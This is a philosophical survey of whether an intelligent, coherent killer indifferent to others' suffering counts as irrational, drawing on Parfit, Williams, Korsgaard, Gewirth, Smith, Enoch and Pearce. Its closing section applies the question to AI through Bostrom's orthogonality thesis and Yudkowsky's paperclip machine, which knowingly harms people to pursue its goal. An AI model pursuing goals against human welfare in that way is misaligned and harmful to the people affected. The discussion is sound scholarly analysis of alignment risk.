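Even if Parfit is right that people have reason to avoid their own agony no matter what they want, it doesn't follow that the killer has a reason to spare anyone. An egoist could agree with Parfit about the indifferent man and still say that other people's agony gives us no reason to act unless we care about it.

So the objectivist needs a separate premise about other people. According to Farnam Street's *Does Anything Matter*, Parfit holds that we can see that we have reasons to prevent other people's agony, though not always conclusive ones, just as we can see that we have a reason to avoid our own, or that 1 + 1 = 2. The *New York Review of Books* reports that Parfit also thought nobody could ever deserve to suffer. If that is right, the killer couldn't defend himself by saying that his victims deserved to suffer.

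An egoist won't find this self-evident, but we can ask him why agony gives him a reason to avoid it. The obvious answer is that it is terrible for the person who feels it, which is just as true of the strangers' agony. He may say that agony gives him a reason only when it is both terrible and his own. Some reasons do depend on our relation to someone, as a mother's reasons to look after her children do. But the egoist must claim more than that a relation can make a reason stronger. He must claim that without it a stranger's agony would not count against anything, which most people will find very hard to believe. The killer may still accept this claim, and this argument doesn't show that he contradicts himself if he does.

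As before, Sobel's principle is no help against the killer, who is not the one who will suffer.

### Parfit's account of irrational desires and acts

Even if the killer has a decisive reason to refrain, we need an account of when it is irrational to act against such a reason. Parfit's account uses the idea of an apparent reason, which someone has when he has a belief whose truth would give him that reason. The man who falsely believes his hotel is on fire has an apparent reason to jump into the canal, but no real one. A desire or act is rational if it depends on beliefs whose truth would give the person reasons for it. It is irrational if the truth of his beliefs would make it clearly and strongly contrary to reason. Parfit adds "clearly and strongly" because he thinks "irrational", like "wicked", is a word for extreme cases.

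Some desires, such as thirst, can't be rational or irrational on this account. If one person likes a sensation that another hates, neither is making a mistake. But what people want for the future can be irrational, and Parfit thinks that many writers miss this because they assess desires without considering what is desired. Richard Brandt, for example, called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly brings the facts to mind. Parfit objects that a desire might pass this test only because the person was incurably insane. He thinks calm reflection can even count against a person. The killer's wish would show that he was irrational if he came to it by thinking quietly about the facts, but not if a hypnotist had given it to him.

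On Parfit's account, a false belief does not make the desire based on it irrational, even if the belief itself is irrational. He imagines wanting to smoke because he believes it will protect his health, on the grounds that a neighbour smoked until the age of a hundred. The belief is irrational, but given that belief, his desire to smoke is not. Similarly, if a deluded man attacked strangers because he believed, against all the evidence, that they were about to release a plague, Parfit would presumably call his belief irrational but not his wish to stop them.

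Our killer has no such belief. He thinks the strangers will suffer and die, and if their suffering and deaths give him strong reasons to spare them, his wish is clearly and strongly contrary to reason. Parfit's examples are mostly about people's attitudes to their own pain, but his account seems to apply here in the same way. So he should conclude that both the wish and the attack are irrational.

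A second killer sincerely believes that other people's suffering gives him no reason to do anything. If he were right, their suffering would give him no reason to hold back. His belief might therefore seem to excuse him, as the belief about the plague excuses the deluded man's wish.

Parfit denies this, because he treats beliefs about reasons differently from other beliefs. He says that a desire that depends on a belief about reasons is rational only if that belief is rational, because being practically rational partly consists in having rational beliefs about what to want and do. Someone who wants agony because he thinks it is good is mistaken in both his belief and his desire, and the first mistake doesn't excuse the second. Believing that he is rational doesn't help him either. The verdict on the second killer is therefore the same as before, provided that it is irrational to believe that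 suffering gives no reason.

The proviso matters. Suppose that the second killer has read Hubin carefully, can answer the standard objections, and has concluded that strangers' suffering gives reasons only to people who care about it. Many sensible philosophers hold this view of reasons, and it would be odd to call all of them irrational. But if the killer's belief is rational and merely false, then Parfit's rule no longer convicts him by way of the belief. (Parfit writes at one point as if the falsity of the belief would be enough, but his official statement of the rule mentions only its rationality.)

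Parfit may have a better answer. The killer's wish probably doesn't depend on his theory of reasons, since he wanted strangers dead before he read any philosophy and would still want them dead if he forgot what he had read. If so, we should ignore his theory and judge the wish by his other beliefs, including the belief that his victims will suffer. This leaves only the killer who wants the deaths because of his theory, and it is hard to imagine how the belief that suffering gives no reason could lead anyone to want them.

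### Lord and Kiesewetter on possessing reasons

In *The Importance of Being Rational* (2018), Errol Lord agrees with Kiesewetter that being rational is responding correctly to the reasons one has. Unlike Parfit's apparent reasons, these are facts within one's reach. Their theories can still explain why it may be rational to jump from a hotel that isn't on fire, since the man may know that there is a smell of smoke and that people are shouting. But they imply, as Parfit's theory does not, that the man who fears a plague is irrational in his attack as well as his belief, because he has no evidence of a plague and plenty of evidence that he is about to kill harmless people.

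The two theories differ over what it takes to have a reason. Kiesewetter requires the fact to be part of the person's evidence. Lord requires the person to be in a position both to know the fact and to use it, by exercising know-how, as the reason it is. A beginner at chess illustrates why the second condition might matter. She can see where every piece stands, and the position of a bishop may be a decisive reason to move her knight. But she can't yet tell what the bishop's position has to do with her knight, so it seems unfair to call her irrational for not moving the knight.

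On Kiesewetter's theory, our original killer has the reason because he knows that his victims will suffer. On Lord's theory, whether he has it depends on what he is able to do. If he sometimes stops himself from hurting a friend because the friend would suffer, he knows how to use this sort of fact as a reason and is not doing so with strangers. But if he has never been able to treat anyone else's pain as a reason not to do something, he seems to be like the beginner, and Lord may have to say that he doesn't possess the reason and isn't irrational for ignoring it. Lord could reply that anyone who avoids his own pain already has the know-how. This is doubtful, since avoiding one's own pain and sparing other people theirs may take different abilities.

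The second killer's belief that suffering gives no reason doesn't excuse him by itself on either theory. He may still be able to respond to suffering, just as people with a bad theory of grammar can still speak grammatically. Misleading evidence does raise a question for Kiesewetter, who argues that nobody can have sufficient evidence that he ought to do something unless he really ought to do it. If the killer grew up among clever and apparently trustworthy people who all taught him that he ought to kill outsiders, Kiesewetter must say either that their testimony was never sufficient evidence or that the killer really ought to kill. The first answer is clearly better, but it means that the facts about suffering available to the killer outweigh everything his teachers told him.

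### Williams's argument

All these verdicts assume that the strangers' suffering can be a reason for someone entirely indifferent to it. Bernard Williams denied this in *Internal and External Reasons* (1979). An internal reason is one that an agent could come to act on through sound deliberation from the motives he already has. An external reason would apply to him even if no such deliberation could lead him to act on it. Williams argued that there are no external reasons.

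He meant "motives" broadly. They include a person's loyalties, projects, emotional reactions and habits of evaluation as well as his desires. Deliberation does more than find means to ends. It can correct false beliefs, and people may also discover a new motive by imagining vividly what an act would be like. So Williams allows that people have many reasons they haven't noticed. The argument runs roughly as follows:

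1. If something is a reason for a person to act, he must be able to act for that reason, and it would then help to explain what he did.
2. Nothing explains an intentional action without connecting with the agent's motives. An external reason is supposed to apply whatever his motives are, so its existence can't explain the action by itself.
3. An external reason could therefore explain an action only if the agent came to believe that he had it and gained a new motive as a result.
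4. Threats or clever rhetoric might also give him a new motive. For the external reason to deserve the credit, he must gain the motive because he is considering the matter correctly, and Williams takes this to mean that he reaches it by deliberating rationally.
5. Rational deliberation has to start from motives the agent already has. But by definition, an external reason is one that he could not reach from those motives.
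6. So there are no external reasons, and people who claim that someone has one are saying something false or confused, or really mean something else.

In *Internal Reasons and the Obscurity of Blame* (1989), Williams describes a man who treats his wife badly. We tell him that he has a reason to be nicer to her. He asks what reason, we say that she is his wife, and he answers that he doesn't care. However we approach the matter, we find nothing in his motives that would lead him to treat her better. Williams says we can still call him ungrateful, selfish or brutal, and say that it would be better if he were nicer to her, but we can't truly say that he has a reason to be nicer.

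In a passage Sobel quotes, Williams says that deliberation corrects a man's factual errors, but not his lack of concern, because every rational agent has a general interest in having accurate information. A killer, for example, needs the truth about his victims' movements to kill them, but he doesn't need to care about them.

Williams also argues that blame can give people reasons, which most subjectivists overlook. Most people want the respect of others, or at least of those they respect. When we blame such a person for ignoring a reason, we may give him one, because he can now deliberate from his wish for respect to better behaviour. Blame can't give a reason in this way to someone who doesn't want anyone's respect, and the killer as we have described him may be such a person.

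### McDowell's and Scanlon's replies

John McDowell, in *Might There Be External Reasons?* (1995), disputes the fourth step. He agrees that the agent would have to gain the new motive by coming to see the matter correctly, but he denies that this would have to happen through deliberation. People with a good upbringing learn to notice when others need help and to care about it, but they don't learn this through arguments. Someone who missed out on such an upbringing might change later through something more like a conversion. If he then saw his situation correctly, he could act for a reason that he had all along, even though no reasoning from his old motives would have led him to it.

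This seems to show that Williams's argument isn't conclusive. But it gives objectivists less than they may have hoped for, because McDowell doesn't think that people who fail to see an external reason are therefore irrational. Their reasoning may be faultless as far as it goes. On his view, the strangers' suffering can be a reason for the killer not to attack, but the killer's fault is that he can't see what matters.

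Williams replied that McDowell had confused the agent's own reasons with those of an ideally good person. Someone who knows he drinks too much has a reason to stay out of the bar that a person with perfect self-control lacks. So we can't work out what a flawed person has reason to do by asking what a perfect one would do. That is true, but McDowell can instead ask what a good judge would see as reasons for this particular person, faults included. The fact that the killer's bullets will hurt people would surely be one of them.

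Williams allows us to call the husband inconsiderate, and Scanlon's reply, in an appendix to *What We Owe to Each Other*, starts from this criticism. To call him inconsiderate is to say that he fails to give weight to his wife's interests. Scanlon argues that this makes sense as a complaint about a deficiency only if he ought to give weight to her interests, and so only if they give him reasons. Otherwise, it would be hard to see what he was failing to notice. Scanlon agrees with Williams, however, that the husband needn't be irrational.

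Williams can say that the husband is deficient by our standards. We want husbands to be considerate, just as we want knives to be sharp, and a blunt knife fails to meet our standard even though it has no reason to be sharp. But when we call the husband cruel, we seem to mean more than that he isn't the sort of husband we want. We think he has got something wrong about how to treat his wife. Scanlon's account of what people mean is more natural here, though what they mean might still be false.

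On Williams's view, the killer in our example has no reason to spare the strangers if there is no sound route from his motives to sparing them. Williams can still condemn the attack, help to stop it and approve of locking the killer up, but he can't say that the killer has overlooked any reason he had to refrain. He can add that in real cases we seldom know that there is no such route. Most people who say they don't care about anyone have some loyalty or fear that could provide one with the help of imagination, and it may be worth trying to find it.

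McDowell and Scanlon can say that the killer has overlooked the most important fact about his situation. But they must also accept that he may have a decisive reason that no argument could get him to recognize, and that pointing it out may do no good. They do not call him irrational. Parfit does, but on his account a person can be irrational even if neither his own reasoning nor anyone else's arguments could change his mind.

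## The view that rational agency rules out murder

Parfit calls the killer irrational, but he has no argument that the killer would have to accept. Some philosophers, most of them influenced by Kant, try to provide one. They start from something the killer can hardly deny, such as the fact that he acts for reasons or has purposes, and argue that this already commits him to respecting the strangers. If any of these arguments works, we were wrong to describe him as coherent.

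Most arguments for this view rest on the idea that some principles are constitutive of agency. As Wallace and Kiesewetter explain the idea, people commit themselves to following these principles whenever they will anything. A killer wills things too, so the principles would bind him.

### Korsgaard's argument from humanity

Korsgaard's objection to instrumentalism left open which ends reason directs people to adopt. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) she argues that everyone must value humanity, by which she means roughly the capacity to reflect on one's desires and decide which of them to act on. We can set out the argument in six steps:

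1. People can step back from a desire and ask whether it is really a reason to act. While they are reflecting, they cannot act on it until they endorse it.
2. To endorse a desire is to adopt a principle of acting on it, which serves as a law for oneself.
3. People choose their principles in the light of their practical identities, which are descriptions under which they value themselves, such as "mother" or "teacher".
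4. A person could give up any one of these identities, but she needs some identity, because without one she would have no reasons and could not act. She has this need because she is a reflective being. So if she treats any identity as a source of reasons, she must value her own humanity.
5. Reasons are public. If her humanity gives her reasons, it gives them to other people too, and theirs gives reasons to her.
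6. So she must value humanity in everyone.

The first three steps don't exclude murder, as Korsgaard recognises. A law has to cover some domain, and these steps don't determine which. An egoist is following a law, and so is someone who always acts on the desire of the moment. The killer might value himself as a hunter of people and make it his law to kill whenever he safely can.

The third step does fit much of ordinary life. Brown (2013) repeats Korsgaard's story of a graduate student who gives elaborate reasons for taking advanced calculus, until another student remarks that the department requires it anyway. Korsgaard thinks the requirement is his real reason, because he accepted it by becoming a student. Gibbard, whom Brown quotes, doubts that every principle involves the agent's identity in this way. Someone who stops to look at a picture may need a consistent rationale for stopping,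 but he identifies with it only in the thin sense that it is a rationale for him to follow.

The fourth step goes from needing a capacity to valuing it. The killer needs to be able to reflect and choose, much as a carpenter needs a hammer. But the carpenter needn't value the hammer for its own sake. Korsgaard would answer that the comparison assumes the killer's project already matters. On her view, the strangers' deaths have no value apart from his choosing them, so he must regard himself as the source of any value they have. But it isn't clear why a source of value must itself be valuable, since a king can confer titles without holding one. The killer might also deny that his project has any value. He may just want the strangers dead, and be content to die himself once they are.

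Most of the dispute has been about the fifth step. Other Kantians have argued that consistency is enough, because if my humanity gives me reasons, yours must give you reasons. Korsgaard agrees with their critics that this isn't enough, since each of us could have our own reasons and always be in conflict. She therefore tries to show that reasons could not be private.

Korsgaard models her argument on Wittgenstein's argument against a private language. Suppose someone gives the name "S" to a sensation that nobody else could ever identify. If whatever makes him feel like saying "S" counts as S, he can never use the word wrongly, and a word he cannot misuse has no meaning. Korsgaard thinks reasons are similar. They can guide us only if we can go against them, so they involve a relation between someone who lays down a law and someone who might disobey it. In solitary reflection, both are parts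 of the same person, but other people can also lay down the law. If you call a man's name in the street, he can walk on, but he will be ignoring you, and he will probably feel that he owes you an explanation.

Korsgaard then imagines that a stranger is tormenting you and you ask how he would like it if someone did that to him. He realises he would resent it and would think the tormentor had an obligation to stop. If he thinks his being a person obliges others to stop, he must accept that your being a person obliges him to stop. She thinks he can't avoid this conclusion by treating your words as mere noise, since he understands them.

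But someone can understand a plea without accepting it as a reason. Chess players, for example, use their understanding of each other's reasons to frustrate each other's plans. Wittgenstein's argument, if sound, shows that reasons must be communicable, but the killer can grasp why the strangers want to live without adopting their reasons. Brown is sympathetic to Korsgaard's project but finds this part of the argument thin.

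The killer can also answer the question in a way Korsgaard doesn't expect. He might say that he would hate to be attacked and would fight back, but that he wouldn't think his attacker had any reason not to attack him. People can fear a bear without resenting it. Few actual killers are so detached, and one who complained bitterly about his treatment in prison would be open to Korsgaard's charge. The coherent killer can avoid that charge by never making such a complaint.

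### Cohen's Mafioso

The philosopher G. A. Cohen, commenting in the same book, describes an idealised Mafioso. The man sees no point in relieving suffering as such, or in keeping a promise because it is a promise. He lives by a code of strength and honour. When the code demands something hideous and he is tempted to run away, he steels himself, because he could not live with himself if he failed.

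Korsgaard describes moral obligation in nearly the same way. She says that an obligation is unconditional when violating it would cost people an identity without which their lives would not seem worth living. The Mafioso's identity matters to him that much, and it requires him to kill. Unlike our killer, who simply wants people dead, he may kill against his inclinations and from something like a sense of duty. Cohen concludes that Korsgaard's account explains why people feel bound by their principles, but explains this equally well whatever those principles are.

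In her reply, Korsgaard accepts that the Mafioso has a real obligation to follow his code, but she says he has a deeper one to give it up. She argues that if he kept asking why strength and honour should matter until no further question remained, he would find that they matter only because his humanity does. He would then have to value humanity in general and could no longer be a Mafioso.

Cohen's example works against the first three steps of Korsgaard's argument, and she can fairly answer with the remaining steps. But that answer works only if she has shown that the Mafioso must value his humanity and that reasons are public. If she hasn't, her concession is awkward, because she would have to say that the Mafioso is obliged to kill, while a Humean would say only that he has some reason to.

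J. David Velleman, in *Willing the Law* (2004), thinks that Korsgaard should concede more, and that her replies to her critics already imply this. Kant held both that a wrongdoer is always an irrational agent and that a wrong act always goes against the balance of the agent's reasons. Velleman keeps the first claim and gives up the second. Someone who pursues both great wealth and a simple life of reflection may weigh his reasons perfectly on every occasion, yet there is something irrational about keeping goals he can't achieve together. Velleman suspects that Williams's cruel husband is in a similar position, since he has some reason to stay married to his wife but treats her like an enemy. His reasons may favour cruelty, but it is irrational to be the sort of man who has those reasons.

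On this view, the attack could be rational even though the killer is not. But to show that the killer is irrational, Velleman would have to find a conflict among the killer's projects, and we have described a killer whose projects don't conflict. The view seems more promising for the Mafioso, who presumably has friends and a family and wants them to trust him.

Mitchell-Yellin (2016), in *Deep Reflection*, defends the stricter reading of Korsgaard, on which immorality is always irrational. He argues that Cohen and Velleman both overlook how far immoral acts come from inadequate reflection. This helps only if we can say what makes reflection adequate without assuming that it leads to morality, which is much the same difficulty Smith had with Shinger and Shcanlon. Bagnoli (2009), in *The Mafioso Case*, proposes that proper reflection requires relating to other people as having equal standing,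 and that immoralists are therefore not fully autonomous. But she doesn't claim that they must become moral on pain of incoherence, only that it would make sense for them to change. The Mafioso may have reasons to do so. It is harder to see why our killer, who already has everything he wants from his way of life, should regard unequal standing as a defect.

### Gewirth's argument from rights

Alan Gewirth (1912–2004) tried to get the same result without relying on anyone's sense of identity. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), he asks what people must accept simply because they act for purposes. Each of them has to go through the argument in the first person:

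1. I act for some purpose.
2. I regard this purpose as good, at least enough to pursue it.
3. Whatever my purposes are, I need freedom and well-being to achieve them.
4. So I must regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods, which I must have.
5. So I must claim a right to them, which implies that other people ought not to interfere with them.
6. I have this right simply because I am an agent with purposes.
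7. So I must grant the same right to every other agent.

Gewirth called the resulting principle the Principle of Generic Consistency. It requires agents to respect the freedom and well-being of others as well as their own. He claimed, as Beyleveld (2012) puts it in *The principle of generic consistency as the supreme principle of human rights*, that agents who reject the principle contradict that they are agents. He did not claim to have proved outright that people have rights to freedom and well-being. A killer can violate the principle, but on Gewirth's view he then denies something he must accept in order to have any purposes at all.

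Beyleveld, who has defended the argument for decades, acknowledges that it has met with widespread scepticism. Much of this concerns the fifth step. I may need something without having a right to it, or thinking that I do. A boxer must stay on his feet to win, but he doesn't think his opponent ought not to knock him down. Similarly, the killer can think "I must stay free" and do everything he can to avoid the police without thinking that they ought to leave him alone. Williams made a related criticism in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). Alasdair MacIntyre, in *After Virtue* (1981), objected that claims to rights presuppose social rules that not every society has had. Claiming a right in a society without those rules would be like presenting a cheque in a society that didn't use money.

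Gewirth replied that if I deny that others ought not to interfere, I accept that they may interfere, and therefore that I may lack what I have just said I must have. This looks like a contradiction only because "must" and "may" are ambiguous. When the killer says that he must have his freedom but the police may take it away, he means that he needs it for his purposes and that no requirement on the police forbids them to take it. The boxer accepts both kinds of claim about his own fight.

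An agent could use the word "right" for something weaker. If the killer says "I have a right to my freedom" and means only that he has reason to defend it, the fifth step is plausible. But the last step then commits him only to agreeing that the strangers have reason to defend their freedom, which gives him no reason to spare them. If he means that everyone else has reason not to interfere, the last step does give him a reason to spare the strangers, but he could have refused to make so strong a claim. Gewirth needs a meaning of "right" on which both steps hold, and it is doubtful that there is one.

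Some people hope a computer can settle whether the argument works. In *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018) encoded it in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that accepts a conclusion only if every inference follows by the rules of its logic. They were interested partly because András Kornai had proposed using Gewirth's principle to limit the dangers of advanced AI. They represented obligations as conditional on circumstances, and added a way to handle words like "I", whose reference depends on the speaker. In 2019 they added a proof of a stronger version of the principle.

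Before encoding the argument, they checked that their background axioms were consistent, because anything follows from inconsistent axioms, including the conclusion that the killer ought to kill. According to *Theory GewirthArgument*, one of the project's files, one automated tool failed to find a model of the axioms, but another found one, which is enough to show consistency.

The work establishes that a version of Gewirth's conclusion follows from a precisely stated set of premises and definitions. This matters because critics have often suspected that the argument's length conceals a gap. But a proof assistant can't check whether the premises are true or whether the formal definition of a right captures what Gewirth meant by one. Someone who rejects the step from need to right can accept that the proof is valid and still object to the premise or definition that permits that step. Fuenmayor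 and Benzmüller describe their contribution as a first step towards formally assessing the principle.

### Smith's ideal agent

When Smith gave up his argument that reflection would make everyone's desires converge, he already had a replacement, which he set out in *A Constitutivist Theory of Reasons* (2013) and other papers. It runs roughly like this:

1. What a thing does as a member of its kind determines what a good one is like. A good toaster toasts well. An agent forms beliefs about the world and acts to realise her desires in it, so an ideal agent does both as well as possible.
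2. These two capacities can conflict. Someone who badly wants to believe that his missing son is alive may satisfy this desire by ignoring the evidence.
3. To keep them in harmony, an ideal agent must want not to interfere with her own exercise of these capacities, and must want to help ensure that she has them to exercise, both now and later.
4. There is no relevant difference between herself at other times and other agents. So she must want to help them and not to interfere with them either.
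5. People have reason to do what their ideal counterparts would want. So everyone has reason to help others and not to interfere with them.

Smith's theory could explain why the killer has a reason to spare the strangers even though none of his actual desires supports doing so. An ideal version of him would have two further desires, including a desire not to interfere with other people's agency, and killing people interferes with their agency about as thoroughly as anything could.

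In *A Critique of Smith's Constitutivism* (2016), Michael Bukoski disputes Smith's claim to have derived these desires from the nature of agency. The third step is open to question. An ideal agent has to avoid wishful thinking, but she could do so because she is very good at following evidence, or because she has no desires that would lead her to ignore it. She doesn't obviously need a separate desire to protect her own capacities, and if she does, an instrumental one might be enough. The killer, for example, could want to see clearly because deceiving himself about the police would soon get him caught.

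The fourth step seems more doubtful still. The killer plans his attack over several weeks, so he relies on his later self to remember the plan and carry it out. He does not rely on the strangers, whose ability to form beliefs and act on their desires is an obstacle to him because they might notice him and run. Smith has to say that an ideal agent would find this difference arbitrary. People who already accept that everyone matters equally will probably agree, but the argument was supposed to show this and cannot assume it. Wallace and Kiesewetter mention Worsnip's general doubt about theories that base reasons on what an ideally coherent agent would want, including Smith's earlier theory. Such theories tend either to have implausible results about what people have reason to do or to include unacknowledged values in their description of the ideal agent. Smith's newer theory seems to face the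 same problem, since an ideal agent may be a killer unless we include concern for others in the description, which would assume what the argument was meant to prove.

### Why be an agent?

Suppose one of these arguments succeeds, and the killer doesn't count as an agent, or is a very poor one, unless he respects other people. David Enoch asks why the killer should care. In *Agency, Shmagency* (2006), Enoch imagines someone who says he is happy to be a "shmagent", a being very much like an agent but without whatever aim agents must have. If agents necessarily aim to value humanity, the killer can still plan and kill as a shmagent.

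Someone who moves the pieces around a chessboard but doesn't care about checkmate may not be playing chess. Telling him so gives him no reason to try for checkmate unless he has a reason to play chess. In the same way, Enoch argues, the standards constitutive of agency give people reasons only if they have a reason to be agents. That reason would have to come from something other than agency, so agency would not be the source of all reasons.

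Luca Ferrero, in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* (2009), replies that one cannot decline to be an agent as one can decline to play a game. Someone who asks why he should be an agent is looking for a reason, and looking for reasons and responding to them already involves exercising agency, so he cannot ask the question from outside agency. Even someone who decides to end his agency by killing himself makes that decision as an agent.

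Velleman gives a similar defence of his own theory, on which agents have a basic drive to understand themselves and act in ways that make sense to them. He says they can't step back from this drive and treat it as an alien influence, because in regarding it as an influence they are already trying to understand themselves.

Enoch can accept that we are stuck with agency and still deny that this gives its standards any authority. A prisoner whose guards force him to play chess every day can't leave the game, yet he may have no reason to win. The comparison is imperfect because the prisoner can think about his situation from outside chess, while nobody can think about reasons without reasoning. I think Ferrero is partly right, because it makes no sense to demand reasons while rejecting every standard for what counts as a reason. If the killer deliberates, he can't consistently dismiss all the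 standards of deliberation.

But this helps with murder only if the inescapable standards forbid it, and the more plausible it is that an aim is inescapable, the less it seems to exclude. Velleman's own theory is an example. He discusses the psychologist Prescott Lecky, who argued in *Self-Consistency* (1945) that people try to behave consistently with their conception of themselves. A pupil who thinks he is a bad speller will resist learning to spell, for the same reason that he refuses to be a thief. Velleman thinks Lecky overstated this. He hopes that people do have such a motive, because it would help to explain how they act for reasons, but he claims only indirect support for it from psychologists' experiments. If they do have it, and if agency requires only acting in a way that makes sense to oneself, then killing will make sense to a man who thinks of himself as a killer.

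The aims that would exclude murder, such as valuing humanity in everyone, are more demanding. The killer seems able to reason, plan and ask philosophical questions without any such aim. If someone insists that he isn't really an agent, Enoch's reply looks strong, because the killer is then plainly an example of an alternative to being an agent.

### Pearce's argument from accurate representation

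David Pearce, a philosopher who campaigns for the abolition of suffering, argued for a similar conclusion in 2013, in a long discussion on the forum LessWrong that began with an introduction to decision theory. He starts from knowledge instead of the will, so his argument doesn't depend on what agents aim at. Put together from several comments, it goes as follows:

1. An ideally rational agent represents the world accurately.
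2. The world includes facts about what experiences are like for those who have them, such as how bad someone's pain feels.
3. To represent these facts fully, one has to represent the experience from the inside. Anyone who did so with a victim's agony would find it as awful as the victim does.
4. Each person's own experiences seem especially important to him only because he has direct access to them and not to anyone else's. This is an illusion that natural selection favoured.
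5. So an ideally rational agent would give equally strong preferences equal weight, whoever has them.

If this is right, the killer is less coherent than he appears because his understanding of the world is incomplete. We have said that he knows his victims will suffer, but Pearce would answer that the killer knows this only as a man blind from birth knows that grass is green.

One participant offered himself as a counterexample. He had burned ants with a magnifying glass, believed they were suffering, and enjoyed it partly for that reason. He said no fact about the ants would change his mind. Pearce replied that the man's enjoyment showed he had misrepresented to himself what he was looking at. If surgeons stimulated a certain part of your brain, Pearce said, you might find everything funny, including your own child drowning. The funniness would seem to belong to the scene, but there is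 nothing funny about a drowning child. On Pearce's view, taking pleasure in a creature's panic is the same sort of mistake.

But this may not be a mistake. Someone can laugh at a drowning child without believing anything false about the child. He may know exactly what is happening and have a horrible reaction to it. To call this a mistake, Pearce has to treat the reaction as part of how the person represents the scene, so that enjoying the panic amounts to taking the panic to be pleasant. But the man with the magnifying glass enjoyed the thought that the ants were suffering.

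Another participant, Ilya Shpitser, objected that rationality gives us no grounds for criticising preferences. He wrote that if he privileges his own interests, he is "at most possibly being a bastard". Foot held a similar view in 1972. Pearce asked him whether a man who steals from his own pension fund is a bastard or irrational. Pearce suggested that if we call this man irrational for neglecting his later self, it is unclear why neglecting other people's interests should be any different.

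One participant also replied that the answer depends on where we draw the boundaries of an agent. We could call the man a thief if we treated each moment of a person's life as a separate agent, or call anyone who robbed a stranger stupid or weak-willed if we treated all sentient beings as one agent. The participant said the usual boundary around a person isn't arbitrary, because persons can make enforceable contracts, unlike their left hands or future selves. That explains why the boundary is useful to us, but it is less clear whether it also settles what is rational. Pearce still needs an argument that it doesn't, and the boundary's evolutionary origin is not enough, since our ability to do arithmetic has an evolutionary origin too.

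Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the forum, gave the most general reply. He imagined a machine that wants only to make paperclips. It could know that it was making people unhappy and frustrating their strongest preferences. It would correctly judge that sparing them was more moral and that turning them into paperclips produced more paperclips, but it would care only about the second judgment. In his view, happiness seems inherently motivating to us because our minds are built to pursue it, and we wrongly imagine that it would motivate any mind that understood it.

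The dispute therefore depends on whether one can represent pain without caring about it. A participant who was trying to find the best version of Pearce's view divided this into two questions. The first is whether someone could feel anguish without wanting it to stop. Perhaps no one could, since the wish for it to stop may be part of what makes it anguish. Heathwood's view that pleasure consists in desire would suggest the same. The second is whether someone must feel anguish in order to know everything about it. They might be able to represent another creature's pain completely through some other state that doesn't hurt, just as we can represent heat without getting hot.

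Pearce's own example of heroin makes his view harder to defend. He said he had heard that injecting it produces pure bliss without desire, and he used this to question Yudkowsky's account of happiness as a form of motivation. But if bliss can occur without motivating anyone, perhaps suffering can too. A killer might then have perfect access to his victims' pain and still have no motivation to stop.

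Even if Pearce is right about both questions, and anyone who fully understood a stranger's agony would feel it and want it to stop, it doesn't follow that he would want to spare the stranger. He could end his own pain by no longer paying attention to the stranger's. Francis Hutcheson noticed in the eighteenth century that if pity were only a wish to be free of our own discomfort, we would run away or shut our eyes. Pearce can reply that someone who shuts his eyes no longer represents the world accurately. But most truths aren't worth attending to at a given moment, and an agent who only wants to achieve his aims may have good reason to ignore a truth that gets in the way. To show that the agent ought to pay attention to the stranger's pain, Pearce needs to claim that either accuracy or the stranger's pain matters for its own sake.

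Pearce has a better case against killers who would stop if they grasped what they were doing. There are probably many such killers. An instrumentalist such as Fehige, who defines desires by what people would feel if they fully pictured an outcome, could agree that these killers are mistaken about what they want. But the killer in our example has fully pictured the outcome and still wants to go ahead.

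## Whether making an AI rational would protect human values

Like the killer, Yudkowsky's paperclip machine knows what its victims feel and plans well, but has different goals. If the killer can reason as well as anyone and still want to kill, better reasoning might not stop such a machine either. Some philosophers and computer scientists nevertheless think that a sufficiently rational AI would be safe for human values. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what they mean by "rational". Most of the debate has been about intelligence, which is a narrower idea.

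### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) claims that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis because he pictures intelligence and final goals as the perpendicular axes of a graph, with a possible agent at nearly every point. For example, an agent could be far more intelligent than any human and want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

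Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, or skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind might not have the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone would support the thesis. If Hume is right, a machine could learn every truth there is, including moral truths, without gaining a new final goal. But Bostrom thinks the thesis could hold even if Hume is wrong and the belief that killing is wrong can move an agent by itself. He gives three ways this might happen:

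- The agent might have other desires strong enough to override whatever the belief moves it to do.
- The agent might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring beliefs of this kind.
- Engineers might build an agent so unlike us that it has nothing corresponding to human beliefs and desires, and still make it pursue any goal they chose.

Bostrom also doesn't need to decide whether Parfit's Tuesday man is irrational, because by "intelligent" he means only good at planning, and the man can plan superbly. Bostrom can even grant that there are objective moral facts and that anyone who fully understood them would act on them, because a superb planner might lack whatever faculty is needed to understand them.

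The thesis is therefore compatible with nearly all the views of rationality we have looked at. Parfit and Korsgaard can both accept it, since both allow that a murderer can be intelligent. For the same reason, the thesis doesn't show that an AI could be fully rational in Parfit's or Korsgaard's sense and still be dangerous. Bostrom chose the narrower notion because he wanted to predict the behavior of powerful systems, which can do great harm whether or not philosophers would call them rational.

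Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, argues for a restricted version of the thesis. He sets aside goals that mention the agent's own intelligence and goals too complicated for any agent to handle. For the rest, he asks what someone who denied the thesis would have to believe. There would have to be some goal G that no efficient agent in the real world could have, and Armstrong thinks several unlikely things would follow:

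- A being with unlimited intelligence and resources that wanted G, and tried to design an efficient agent to pursue it, would fail.
- A human society would fail too, even if it badly wanted to design such an agent and had a million years to do it.
- No rich and highly motivated society, human or alien, could achieve G by its own efforts.
- No course of training and no evolutionary pressure could produce an efficient agent that pursued G.

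He finds it especially hard to believe that a determined human society could not achieve G. This may be weaker evidence than he thinks, because people can pursue a strange goal to escape a threat, without wanting the goal for its own sake. Their success would show that intelligent agents can pursue G successfully, but someone who thinks that no intelligent agent could have G as a final value already accepts that.

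The point about training and design is more direct, and so is Armstrong's observation about the goals people have had. Humans have included serial killers, saints and the crowds who enjoyed public executions. If we could copy a human brain in software, we could build an AI with any goal that a single person has ever had. That seems to be enough to show that an AI could have the goal of killing strangers, at least.

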